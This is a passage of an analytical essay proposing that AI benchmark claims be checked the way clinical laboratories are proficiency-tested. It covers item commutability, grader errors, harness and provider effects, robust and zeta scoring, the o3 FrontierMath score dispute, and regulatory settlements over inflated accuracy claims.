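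Test items should be as untidy as real requests. They probably also need the same mix of topics and the same share of cases where the model should ask a clarifying question or decline to guess. But a realistic-looking item can still be unusually easy for a particular model, and the only way to find out is to test the model on both real and constructed items and compare the results.

Suppose a provider obtains 1,000 real requests, with the customers' permission, and writes 1,000 items meant to resemble them. It mixes the two sets, runs them on several models under the same settings, and has experts mark the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Two of the models might score as follows:

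| | Constructed items | Real requests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 92% | 90% | 2 points |
| Model B | 93% | 84% | 9 points |

Model B leads by one point on the constructed items but trails by six on real requests. This 7-point difference has a standard error of about 1.9 if the errors are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The constructed items are therefore not commutable for this pair of models. If both models had lost the same 5 points on real requests, the comparison between them would have been valid, but their scores on the constructed items would still have overstated how well they work for customers.

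The provider should decide before the test how large a difference it will accept. INSTAND's team set limits of 15% for testosterone and 20% for the other two hormones, based on what matters clinically.

An AI provider can also copy a real request, tidy the copy into a test item, and give the models both versions. This was not possible in the hormone study, where the fresh and processed samples came from different pools of serum. Any consistent difference in results between the two versions must come from the tidying. If the tidying has not changed the right answer, the same answer key works for both versions, which halves the experts' work.

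Full commutability studies are rare in medicine because they are so demanding. The 2024 paper on EQA providers describes the usual recommendation, which is to measure fresh samples from at least 30 patients with as many methods as possible. Very ill patients cannot give large amounts of blood, and each new batch of material would need another study. The paper also stresses that commutability depends on the methods compared and the limits chosen, so a provider cannot establish it once for a material and rely on it for every method.

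The same applies to AI items, because the tidy versions may be easier for a new model than they were for its predecessors. However, copying real requests costs almost nothing, so a provider could include a few hundred in every round.

Experts will disagree about the right answers to some of these requests, and others may have no right answer. If a provider drops these, the real requests that remain will resemble exam questions, so it should report how many it dropped and why.

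### Errors in automatic grading

Most AI evaluators use software to mark answers because there are thousands of them. Simple rule-based graders tend to reject correct answers. A question in PHYBench, one of the benchmarks in the Yale audit, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls of weight P. GPT-5.6-Sol answered P/(3√6) and the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave the answer no credit. The physicists reviewed 56 PHYBench questions and found grading errors of this general kind in 40 and model errors in only 3.

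Long answers in plain language need a more flexible grader, usually another model with a rubric, which lists the points a good answer should or should not contain. Such graders can miss serious errors. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted one clinical error in each of many AI-written medical answers and had a model grade both versions. Twelve clinical reviewers examined a sample and judged, in 80% of their reviews, that the planted error would change a diagnosis or treatment.

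The researchers then calculated how often the original answer scored higher than the altered one, counting ties as half. A perfect grader would get 1, and one that couldn't distinguish the answers would get 0.5. The result was 0.599 on HealthBench, a benchmark that OpenAI built with doctors, and close to 0.5 on a version for professionals. Ties were the most common outcome. In one example, a hundredfold error in a dose did not noticeably change the score. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors rubrics caught least often, because nobody can list every wrong number in advance.

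Looking things up helps detect errors but also produces more false alarms. Farrow and colleagues used software to check each statement against search results in 380 pairs of answers where both answers had received the same rubric score. The software flagged about 78% of the planted errors. It also flagged something in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those flags were justified.

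A provider can measure its grader's error rates by giving it answers that experts have already marked, and then use those rates to correct the scores. Suppose a grader rejects 3% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. A model that is right 92% of the time will score 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.20, or 90.8%, and one that is right 88% of the time will score 87.8%. The grader's errors shrink a four-point difference to three. Subtracting 0.20 from each score and dividing by 0.77 recovers the true figures.

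This correction works only if the grader's error rate is the same for every model. The grader may miss more mistakes in long, confident answers than in terse ones, so experts need to mark a random sample of each model's answers.

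## Which results can fairly be compared with each other?

Clinical schemes score laboratories within peer groups because processed samples can give different results on different makes of analyser. If freeze-dried serum reads 10% too high on one make, a laboratory that uses that make and reports the true value probably has a fault, and only a comparison with its peers would reveal it. However, if a whole peer group is wrong in the same way, its laboratories can all still pass.

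Scores for AI models also depend on the method. In clinical testing, freeze-drying can distort the reading from a test sample while patients' results are still right. But when poor software around an AI model lowers its score, customers who use that software usually get worse answers too. An AI scheme should therefore group results by method mainly to find out why scores differ, and should be slower than a clinical scheme to excuse a low score.

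### What counts as a method

The "method" behind an AI score includes the model version, the harness, the tools, the provider (the company whose servers run the model) and the reasoning effort, which is how much computation the model may use to reason before it answers.

The harness matters most when the model works as an agent. Epoch AI reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, which tests models on repairing real software, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. The programming interface used to reach the model can also affect the score. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on tau-bench, a simulated customer-service test, between its own interface and the standard one that most companies support. The choice of the second model that plays the customer in tau-bench can also shift the score.

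Other settings hardly matter. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures with the open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, and the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. The test has only 198 questions, so a single run has a standard error of about 3 points, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI repeated runs with the same settings. A scheme only needs separate groups for settings that change scores by more than chance and by enough to matter to a customer. Making a group for every prompt would leave only one result in each, with nothing to compare it to.

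Developers sometimes mix scores produced by different methods when they compare their models with rivals. Moonshot AI's model card for Kimi K3 gives results on DeepSWE, another software test. Moonshot ran Kimi K3 in its own Kimi Code harness, took the score of one rival, GLM-5.2, from that model's release announcement, and took the other rivals' scores from the official leaderboard. Moonshot discloses all this in the card and adds that Kimi K3 scores 67.3 on the leaderboard with a simple shared harness called mini-SWE-agent. That score can fairly be compared with the rivals' leaderboard scores.

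### Changing methods between releases

A developer's scores for its own successive models can be just as hard to compare, because the test conditions change. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a command line, a file editor and a planning tool. For Claude 4 it ran all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned reasoning off. For Opus 4.6 it turned reasoning on and averaged 25 trials. For Opus 4.7 it went back to 5 trials and used maximum reasoning effort. Google averaged 10 trials for Gemini 3. OpenAI averaged 4 trials for o3-mini and has used only 477 tasks since that model. Epoch AI attributes the missing 23 tasks in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini tests to infrastructure problems.

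Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging 25 trials instead of 5 makes a score steadier without pushing it up or down. Leaving out tasks can shift the score, within limits. For example, a model that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%. On the full set of 500, it would score 66.8% if it failed all 23 missing tasks and 71.4% if it solved them all. The omission could easily explain a two-point lead, but not a ten-point one.

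The effect of turning on reasoning or removing a tool has no such limit, and nobody can work it out afterwards from the published score. The only remedy is to run the old model again with the new method. Laboratories do something similar when they replace an analyser, running samples on both machines to see how much the readings differ.

### Two scores for one model on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these figures from a statement by ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test.

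The two setups differ in what information they retain. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

OpenAI had argued for such a setup in July, after an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each move while gradually losing the record of what it had tried. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about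 a sixth as much output.

OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product. It complained that the standard harness handicaps the model in a way that users of those products never experience, which would make the harness not commutable, in laboratory terms.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. The Decoder also describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked some features. If it had, running the same harness for everyone would not have treated every developer alike.

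For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both setups at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% takes the best score from each column, so it mixes two effort levels. The gap is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, because reasoning effort makes a large difference in the standard harness and almost none with the adapter. No single correction could therefore convert a standard score into an adapted one. Surprisingly, a little reasoning did worse in the standard harness than none. Perhaps a model that cannot reason privately writes more of its reasoning in the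 notes, which the harness keeps.

The choice of setup can change which model comes first. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, behind GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard harness, almost nine points ahead of Astra. Astra's lead of about two points in *Results* is less convincing, because GPT-6 Astra's adapted scores vary by three points between effort levels.

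Each figure supports a different claim. The 100% supports a statement by OpenAI that Astra can master these games when it runs with the memory features OpenAI provides. This figure is relevant to a company that buys an OpenAI product with those features. The 70.3% supports a comparison of models under the same minimal conditions. It is more useful to a company that connects several developers' models to its own simple software and wants to switch between them.

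GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on the standard harness and its 99.9% on an adapted one should not be used interchangeably. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported this gap, but its headline overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% with similar memory settings, so the newer model must have contributed a good deal, although the 38.3% comes from OpenAI's own test on the public games. Comparing GPT-5.6's 7.8% with GPT-6's 99.9% exaggerates the progress, because only the first is a standard score. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement.

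ARC Prize has committed to publishing both results on its leaderboard, with each setup labelled. A testing scheme for reliability claims could adopt the same rule and run every model once in a shared harness and once in the setup its developer recommends. The developer's setup would have to be one that customers can buy. Labels matter as much as the second run, because the *Results* page lists GPT-5.6's standard score and GPT-6's adapted score in the same column.

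Some results belong in neither group. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won ARC Prize's 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%, slightly above Astra's standard score. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes competition entries as purpose-built systems that run under strict limits on computation, so it would make no sense to rank Tufa Labs above OpenAI based on these scores.

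### The same weights from different providers

Open-weight models offer the closest AI equivalent to a laboratory peer group. Many companies run the same downloaded weights on their own servers and sell access to them. They all claim to supply the same model, so their scores on the same test should agree, just as results from laboratories using the same analyser should.

Epoch AI ran several open-weight models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant, and every model's results varied by provider. Many of the causes were mundane. Some providers rejected requests when they were busy, and some cut answers off well below the length they advertised. Amazon's Bedrock service did not correctly receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers, so gpt-oss performed the same at all three effort levels.

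Providers also served the then-new GLM-4.6 noticeably less well than the more established Qwen3. This is awkward for a testing scheme, since buyers most want results for new models.

Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers. That is fair to a customer, who gets no answer either way, but the score doesn't show whether the model is running badly or the server is overloaded. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a check of providers' settings that leaves timeouts and server errors out of the pass rates and reports them as a separate error rate.

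That check is part of a wider effort by Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models. After it released Kimi K2 Thinking, users kept reporting strange benchmark scores from other companies' services. Many of these services had used the wrong settings for randomness, but Moonshot also found widespread differences that settings did not explain. It released a set of tests called the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside Kimi K2.6, and Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes the six checks:

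- A preliminary check establishes whether the service enforces the required settings. A service that fails goes no further.
- OCRBench, which takes five minutes, shows whether the service can handle images at all.
- MMMU Pro tests a wider variety of images.
- AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, requires very long answers. These expose memory faults, and damage from storing the weights less precisely, that short tests miss.
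- A tool-calling test compares when and how the model calls outside software.
- SWE-Bench tests complete programming jobs. Moonshot has not released its version of this one.

Moonshot's own service provides the reference scores, which are 91.0 on OCRBench, 98.4 on AIME 2025 and 78.8 on the image part of MMMU Pro. The test sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models so they can find faults before customers do, and it has promised a public leaderboard of the providers' results.

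Unlike an ordinary benchmark, the tool-calling test has no answer key. The version in EvalScope, a testing toolkit, sends a provider 2,000 of Moonshot's prompts and checks whether the model calls a tool in the same cases as on Moonshot's service. The result is an F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of the provider's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and R (recall) is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the provider also made.

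vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly correct weights can perform in the wrong software. An engineer ran Kimi K2, an older model, on vLLM, an open-source program for serving models. In about 4,000 requests it made 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's service had made 1,286. The main fault was that vLLM left out the marker that tells the model to begin its reply, so the model often just continued the conversation in plain text. vLLM also garbled some conversation histories and rejected usable calls whose labels had a slightly unusual form.

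After repairs, the number of valid calls rose to 1,007. Precision was 81.96% and recall 85.24%, for an F1 of 83.57%. The other 318 calls were still invalid, often because the model tried to use tools not listed in the request. Moonshot's service has extra software that blocks such calls, so part of its advantage comes from that software rather than the weights.

A provider's F1, such as 83.57%, is hard to interpret without the F1 between two runs of Moonshot's own service. The model's output is partly random, so even those two runs would not match perfectly, and the F1 between them is the realistic maximum for any provider.

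The vLLM case also shows why a peer group needs an outside reference. If four of five providers had run the unrepaired software, their broken results would have set the group's median, and the one provider with a working model would have looked like the outlier. Moonshot's reference scores prevent this, but Moonshot sells access to Kimi and so competes with the companies it checks. Most of its tests are also public, so a provider could recognise them and give them special treatment. An independent scheme could get reference scores by running the published weights itself, and could keep its prompts private.

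### Scoring a small group

Suppose five providers serve the same open-weight model and score 80, 79, 81, 80 and 70 on a test. The last one looks faulty, but the ordinary calculation does not flag it. The mean is 78 and the standard deviation is 4.53, so the provider with 70 gets a z-score of only −1.77. Its low score has lowered the mean and increased the standard deviation used to judge it. With five participants, this method cannot produce a z-score larger than 1.79 in magnitude, so no result can reach the warning level of 2.

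A robust z-score avoids this by using medians. The median score is 80. The five scores differ from it by 0, 1, 1, 0 and 10, and the median difference is 1. Multiplying this by 1.483 gives a spread of 1.483, which is comparable to a standard deviation when errors follow a normal distribution. The provider that scored 70 now has a z-score of (70 − 80) / 1.483, or about −6.7, far beyond the limit of 3.

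However, a spread based on five results can be much too small by chance. If the scores had been 80, 80, 80, 79 and 70, the median distance would have been 0, and even the provider that scored 79 would have had an infinite z-score.

The spread should therefore never be smaller than the sampling error of the scores. If each provider answers its own random set of n questions and is right 80% of the time, the sampling error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). The table uses this figure or the observed 1.48, whichever is larger:

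| Questions per provider | Sampling error | Spread used | z-score of the provider with 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.7 points | 5.7 | −1.8 |
| 100 | 4.0 points | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 2.8 | −3.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | 1.48 | −6.7 |

With 50 questions, the ten-point shortfall could easily be bad luck. With 200, the provider still fails, but the minimum spread protects providers with smaller shortfalls. Using the observed spread, a provider that scored 76 on 200 questions would get −2.7, which is a warning, but using the sampling error it would get only −1.4.

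The median of so few results is uncertain. If errors are normally distributed, its standard error is about 1.25 times the spread divided by the square root of the number of providers, or 0.56 times the spread for five providers. Reducing it below ISO's threshold of 0.3 times the allowed standard deviation would require at least 18 providers. In the 200-question case, including this uncertainty raises the z-score's denominator from 2.8 to about 3.2 and brings the z-score to −3.1, which is only just a failure.

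Giving every provider the same questions makes the test more sensitive to differences between them, because an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together. Suppose the model always answers 140 of 200 questions correctly, always fails 20, and gets each of the other 40 right half the time. It averages 80%, and only those 40 questions make its score vary between runs. The sampling error is then 1.6 points, compared with 2.8 if each provider gets a different random set. A scheme provider can estimate this error by running the test several times on each service, and averaging the runs reduces it further.

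## What should happen when a developer's figure and an outside figure disagree?

A gap between a developer's figure and an outside one can come from chance, a mistake on either side, different test conditions or a false claim. An accusation of dishonesty is hard to take back, so a testing scheme should rule out the innocent explanations first, starting with those that are quickest to check.

### Could the gap be due to chance?

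The zeta score shows whether chance could explain the gap:

zeta = (developer's figure − outside figure) / √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here u₁ and u₂ are the standard uncertainties of the two figures. In a simple test, each is the standard error of the score. Calibration laboratories often use a related measure, E_n, which uses expanded uncertainties instead. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard uncertainty, which gives a confidence interval of about 95% around the result.

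Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment*, a leaflet for laboratories, gives zeta the same limits as the z-score, with a warning above 2 and a failure at 3 or above. E_n has a single limit, and a result passes only if E_n is below 1.

Suppose a developer reports that its model got 98% of 1,000 items right, and an evaluator finds 95.5% on 500 comparable items. The standard errors are 0.44 and 0.93 points, which combine to 1.03. Zeta is 2.5 / 1.03, or about 2.4, which is a warning. The combined expanded uncertainty is 2.05 points, so E_n is about 1.2, which is a failure.

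The developer could announce that its claim drew only a warning while the evaluator announced that it failed, and both would be citing an accepted statistic. A scheme therefore has to choose its rule before the round begins. Since E_n is half of zeta here, choosing E_n means failing every claim with a zeta of 2 or more.

A strict limit accuses more honest developers, and a lenient one misses more real shortfalls. The American rule for laboratories, which counts failures over three rounds, offers a way out. The table compares three rules for tests of the size in the example, assuming that sampling is the only source of error:

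| Rule for failing a claim | Accurate claims wrongly failed as too high | Real shortfalls of 2.5 points caught |
|---|---|---|
| Zeta of 2 or more in one round (the E_n limit) | 2.3% | 67% |
| Zeta of 3 or more in one round | 0.1% | 28% |
| Zeta of 2 or more in two of three rounds | 0.4% | about 70% |

The third rule catches as many shortfalls as the first and wrongly fails far fewer accurate claims, but it takes longer. A provider that needs a quicker answer can run more items after a warning. If it ran 1,500 new items and the gap was still 2.5 points, zeta would be 3.6. The provider should calculate zeta from the new items alone, because it ran them only after the first batch looked bad, and including that batch would bias the result towards failure.

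A developer could exploit a weakness in both statistics. The Analytical Methods Committee (AMC) of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry warns that if the uncertainty of the assigned value is large enough to matter in the formula, it is large enough to cast doubt on the test. In the example, the evaluator's small sample accounts for about four-fifths of the combined variance. If the evaluator had tested only 100 items, the same 2.5-point gap would give a zeta of 1.2, and the developer would pass because the sample was so small.

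A developer can also lower its zeta score by stating a larger uncertainty. If it gave its 98% a standard uncertainty of 2 points, zeta would fall to 1.1. A scheme should allow this only if developers print the uncertainty wherever they advertise the figure, since "98%, give or take 4 points" is much less impressive. Eurachem notes that a bad zeta score can mean that the result is wrong, that its stated uncertainty is too small, or both.

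### Looking for the cause

Laboratories have a set order for investigating a failed result. Kristensen and Meijer's *Interpretation of EQA results and EQA-based trouble shooting* describes a flowchart developed by a Norwegian quality assessment programme. The programme asked 69 laboratories with deviating results to work through the first version, and 39 replied. They traced 81% of the errors to themselves, 15% to the scheme provider and 4% to both. Copying errors were the most common kind, at 72%, so the programme moved them to the top of the flowchart. These figures are the laboratories' own diagnoses, but it makes sense to start with a common cause that is easy to check.

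The advice from the standards body CLSI, which Ricós and colleagues summarise, is to sort errors into clerical mistakes, faults of procedure, faults of method, failings of staff, and errors nobody can explain. Most of these causes have a counterpart in AI testing:

| Possible cause | Question for a laboratory | Question for an AI test |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical error | Did someone copy the result wrongly? | Does the published figure match the records, and did the grader read the answers correctly? |
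| Faulty sample | Did the provider send a mislabelled or spoiled vial? | Is the question ambiguous, or its answer key wrong? |
| Wrong peer group | Did the provider compare the laboratory with users of another method? | Did both sides use the same model version, harness, reasoning effort and number of tries? |
| Method fault | Does the analyser or a batch of reagent have a fault? | Did the software lose requests, cut off answers or limit computation too tightly? |
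| Operator fault | Did staff depart from the procedure? | Did the tester choose a wrong setting, or the developer report only its best run? |

The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* contains examples of several of these. In January 2026, Epoch AI found that its grader had mishandled one of the 48 private problems in this set of research-level mathematics. Epoch AI had kept the models' answers, so it could regrade them without rerunning the models. GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 turned out to have solved the problem, which was worth 2.1 points.

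Epoch AI also found a mistake in the wording of another problem. Regrading could not fix this because the models had answered the wrong question, so Epoch AI reran the corrected problem on every model that had scored above 10%. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it.

Comparing a laboratory with the wrong group can produce many false failures. Kristensen and Meijer cite a study in which 38% of participants did poorly against a common target value. The share fell to 10% when the provider used a separate target for each method, and to 4% with a separate target for each batch of reagent. The Norwegian flowchart checks the comparison group late because, after checking for copying errors, it follows the order of a testing round, from preparing the samples to interpreting the report. In AI testing, this check should come near the beginning, since the developer and the outside tester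 only have to compare their settings. A difference in settings explains the gap, but does not excuse the developer if customers get the settings that produced the lower score.

Connection faults can have a large effect on a model's score. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the same 48 problems in July 2025, eight runs failed because of network errors or timeouts, and Epoch AI generally had to count them as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem, for a score of 2%. If it had also solved the eight problems in the failed runs, it would have scored 19%. That is very unlikely for a model that solved only one of the other 40, but a developer disputing the result could fairly ask for a rerun. A limit on computation can also distort scores, and Epoch AI raised its limit tenfold in November 2025 after models increasingly reached it.

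Many of these causes can't be seen in a final percentage, so the two sides should exchange item-level records, which give the exact question, the model's full answer, the mark, the settings and any errors for every attempt. If both sides used the same items, the records also allow a more sensitive comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 shared items, the developer's run got 980 right and the evaluator's got 955. If the results are treated as independent, the difference of 25 items has a standard error of 7.9, which gives a z of 3.2. The records might show that the two runs were marked differently on only 35 items, with 30 right only in the developer's run and 5 right only in the evaluator's. The standard error is then √35, or 5.9, and z is 4.2. More usefully, the two sides now have 35 items to examine instead of 1,000.

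Exchanging records reveals the questions, so the provider should retire those questions afterwards. A developer may have good reason to withhold some of its own records, such as a model's hidden reasoning. In that case, the developer could show them to a third party that both sides trust.

If the records do not settle the matter, the two sides can agree on the items, model version and settings, then run the test again together. Kristensen and Meijer advise laboratories to store each test sample at least until the report arrives, because analysing it again can rule out many possible causes. The equivalent for a developer is to keep the tested version of its model available until the dispute is over, because an update could otherwise make the rerun impossible.

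Finding a cause does not guarantee that anyone acts on it. *Managing Deviating EQA Results*, a survey of laboratories that test tumours for genetic markers, covers 514 incorrect or failed results between 2015 and 2018. The laboratories took appropriate corrective action in 72.4% of cases. Their own checks had missed most of the errors, which they noticed only when they reviewed their external quality assessment (EQA) results. The survey includes fewer than half of the deviating cases, and the laboratories that did not respond may well have done worse.

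### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known dispute over a developer's benchmark score concerns o3, which OpenAI announced in December 2024 as its strongest reasoning model. The company said o3 could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath's problems, when no other available model solved more than about 2%. OpenAI released o3 the following April. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3* reports that Epoch AI published its own result of close to 10% on 18 April.

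Chance cannot explain this gap. OpenAI reported 25%, possibly on an earlier set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI measured 10% on 290 problems. With those sample sizes, the standard errors are 3.2 and 1.8 points, which gives a zeta score of about 4.1.

Epoch AI suggested on its benchmark page that the figures might differ because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, allowed the model more computation, or tested it on a different problem set. ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, gave a fourth explanation. According to a BusinessGhana news report, it described the public o3 as a different model tuned for chat and product use, and said every released version used less computation than the one it had tested. Wenda Zhou, an OpenAI employee, said the company had optimised the released model for cost and speed, which might lead to different benchmark results.

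The change of problems is unlikely to fully explain the gap. Suppose the later set of 290 problems kept the 180 earlier ones and added new ones. A model that had solved 45 of the 180 would score 45 / 290, or 15.5%, even if it failed every added problem. Epoch AI had moved ten problems into a public sample that it did not score. If o3 had solved all ten, its minimum score would still be 12%. To score 10%, the released model would have had to fail nearly all the new problems and also do worse on the old ones.

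More computation probably explains much of the gap. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, said in December that o3 had passed 25% in "aggressive test-time compute settings", and OpenAI's published results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The headline figure was therefore the top of a range. A smaller model, o3-mini, had a similar gap. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's 32% with Epoch AI's 11%, and quotes Epoch AI as saying it lacked full insight into OpenAI's methods. Similar gaps for two models suggest a general difference in how OpenAI and Epoch AI ran the benchmark.

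Some critics suspected that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems, because it had commissioned them and held most of the solutions. Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* quotes Epoch AI's Elliot Glazer, who believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had finished its own evaluation. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes a plan for 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. A much lower score on those 50 than on the other 250 would be a crude sign of a leak. For a model that solves about 25% of problems, the difference would have to be about 13 points to be statistically significant.

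Five runs could have separated the four explanations. The first would repeat Epoch AI's test, and each of the other four would change one condition to match OpenAI's: the harness, the amount of computation, the problem set or the model. If the four effects did not add up to 15 points, the conditions must have interacted, and a few more runs would show how. Outsiders could not do this because the December version of the model was not on sale.

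OpenAI's 25% may well have been correct for the system it tested, but it was a poor guide to the product that customers received four months later. OpenAI needed to replace or relabel the figure when the product changed. Epoch AI's 10% is the better estimate for the released o3. However, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* notes that a 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so neither figure is a clean measure of mathematical ability.

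### What happens to laboratories that keep failing

American law treats a laboratory's first bad result mainly as a problem to fix. After any unsatisfactory round, the laboratory has to arrange the training and technical help it needs, take remedial action and keep a record of it for two years. Under eCFR's *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a laboratory also scores zero if it misses a round or sends its results late. Regulators may make an exception for a laboratory that had suspended patient testing, gave notice in time and took part in the previous two rounds.

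Scoring an absence as zero removes the incentive to withdraw when a poor score looks likely. Vendors of legal AI tools have been free to withdraw in this way. In a voluntary AI scheme, a zero would be misleading because nobody would have measured anything. The scheme could instead record that the developer withdrew, the date, and the claim that remains unchecked.

CMS, the federal agency in charge, may sanction a laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three. According to FindLaw's *Condition*, which reproduces the regulation, CMS may instead order training or technical assistance for a first such failure, unless patients are in immediate danger, the laboratory cannot show that it has addressed the problem, or its record is poor.

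The more serious penalties, listed in CustomsMobile's *Available sanctions*, are suspension, limitation or revocation of the laboratory's certificate. CMS can also require a plan of correction, monitor the laboratory on site or fine it, and eCFR's *Civil money penalty* provides for larger fines when problems recur or go uncorrected. Laboratories can also lose payments from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, which would harm many of them more than a fine.

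A 2008 version of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart R--Enforcement Procedures* sets out the enforcement steps. CMS sends the laboratory a written notice with its reasons and allows at least 10 days for a reply. If CMS goes ahead, it gives at least 15 more days' notice, or 5 if patients are in immediate danger. The laboratory can take the decision to an administrative law judge, according to a ruling published by HHS, the federal health department. But CMS may impose its milder measures, other than fines, before that hearing. It can also demand a list of the laboratory's clients and write to them about the problem. If the laboratory has not corrected serious faults within 12 months, it loses its Medicare approval, and CMS moves to suspend, limit or revoke its certificate.

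A laboratory that loses approval for a test must pass two consecutive rounds of proficiency testing before resuming it, according to FindLaw. *Frequently Asked Questions*, from New York's Wadsworth Center, tells laboratories to identify, correct and document the cause of the failure before they attempt those rounds. Medicare and Medicaid payments stop for six months in the meantime.

AI developers have no equivalent certificate to lose, but a scheme could copy the warnings to customers and the requirement to pass twice before a claim returns to good standing. The timing would have to change, because with three rounds a year and 12 months to correct a fault, a developer could replace a model before the process ended. AI test items cost little to send, so a provider could hold the second and third rounds within a few weeks of the first.

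### Accuracy claims and the law

False claims about accuracy can already break consumer protection law. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed settlement with Workado, a company whose software was meant to detect AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that in independent testing it was only 53% accurate on general-purpose content, which is hardly better than tossing a coin.

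Workado had said that it developed the tool using varied material such as blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the FTC traced the problem to the underlying model, which it said had learned to classify only academic writing. Even a carefully measured score of 98% on academic papers would not have supported the advertisement.

The FTC approved the final order against Workado on 28 August 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* notes. Workado may make claims about how well its detection products work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them at the time. It must also keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and submit a compliance report after one year and then annually for three more years.

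A company under an order that requires evidence at the time of a claim cannot publish a benchmark figure first and look for support after someone disputes it. But the FTC's order binds only Workado, and the agency has not said exactly what evidence would be enough. In *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), the law firm Crowell & Moring describes the standard for AI performance claims as still developing and expects it to involve information about how a company trained and tested its model. A good result in an independent blind test would presumably help, though no court has had to decide that in this case.

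Texas reached an earlier settlement with Pieces Technologies, which sold software that summarised patients' conditions for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying it with patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found the company's metrics likely inaccurate and possibly deceptive to hospitals.

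According to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, the settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. The company told Healthcare Dive that the agreement was not a financial settlement, and told the HIPAA Journal that it lasts five years but the state can end it after one. Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate, so the case does not establish the software's true error rate.

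To show with 95% confidence that severe hallucinations occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours of work. A developer that advertises a rate this low should be able to explain how it did the equivalent, or how it estimated the rate from less evidence. The definition of "severe" matters just as much, because a narrow enough definition can make almost any rate true.

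Both settlements concern small companies that made striking numerical claims about specific products. A one- or two-point exaggeration on a benchmark would be much harder to pursue, since a regulator would have to show that it was real and mattered to buyers. Most disputes between developers and evaluators will need a procedure outside the courts.

### A procedure for disputed claims

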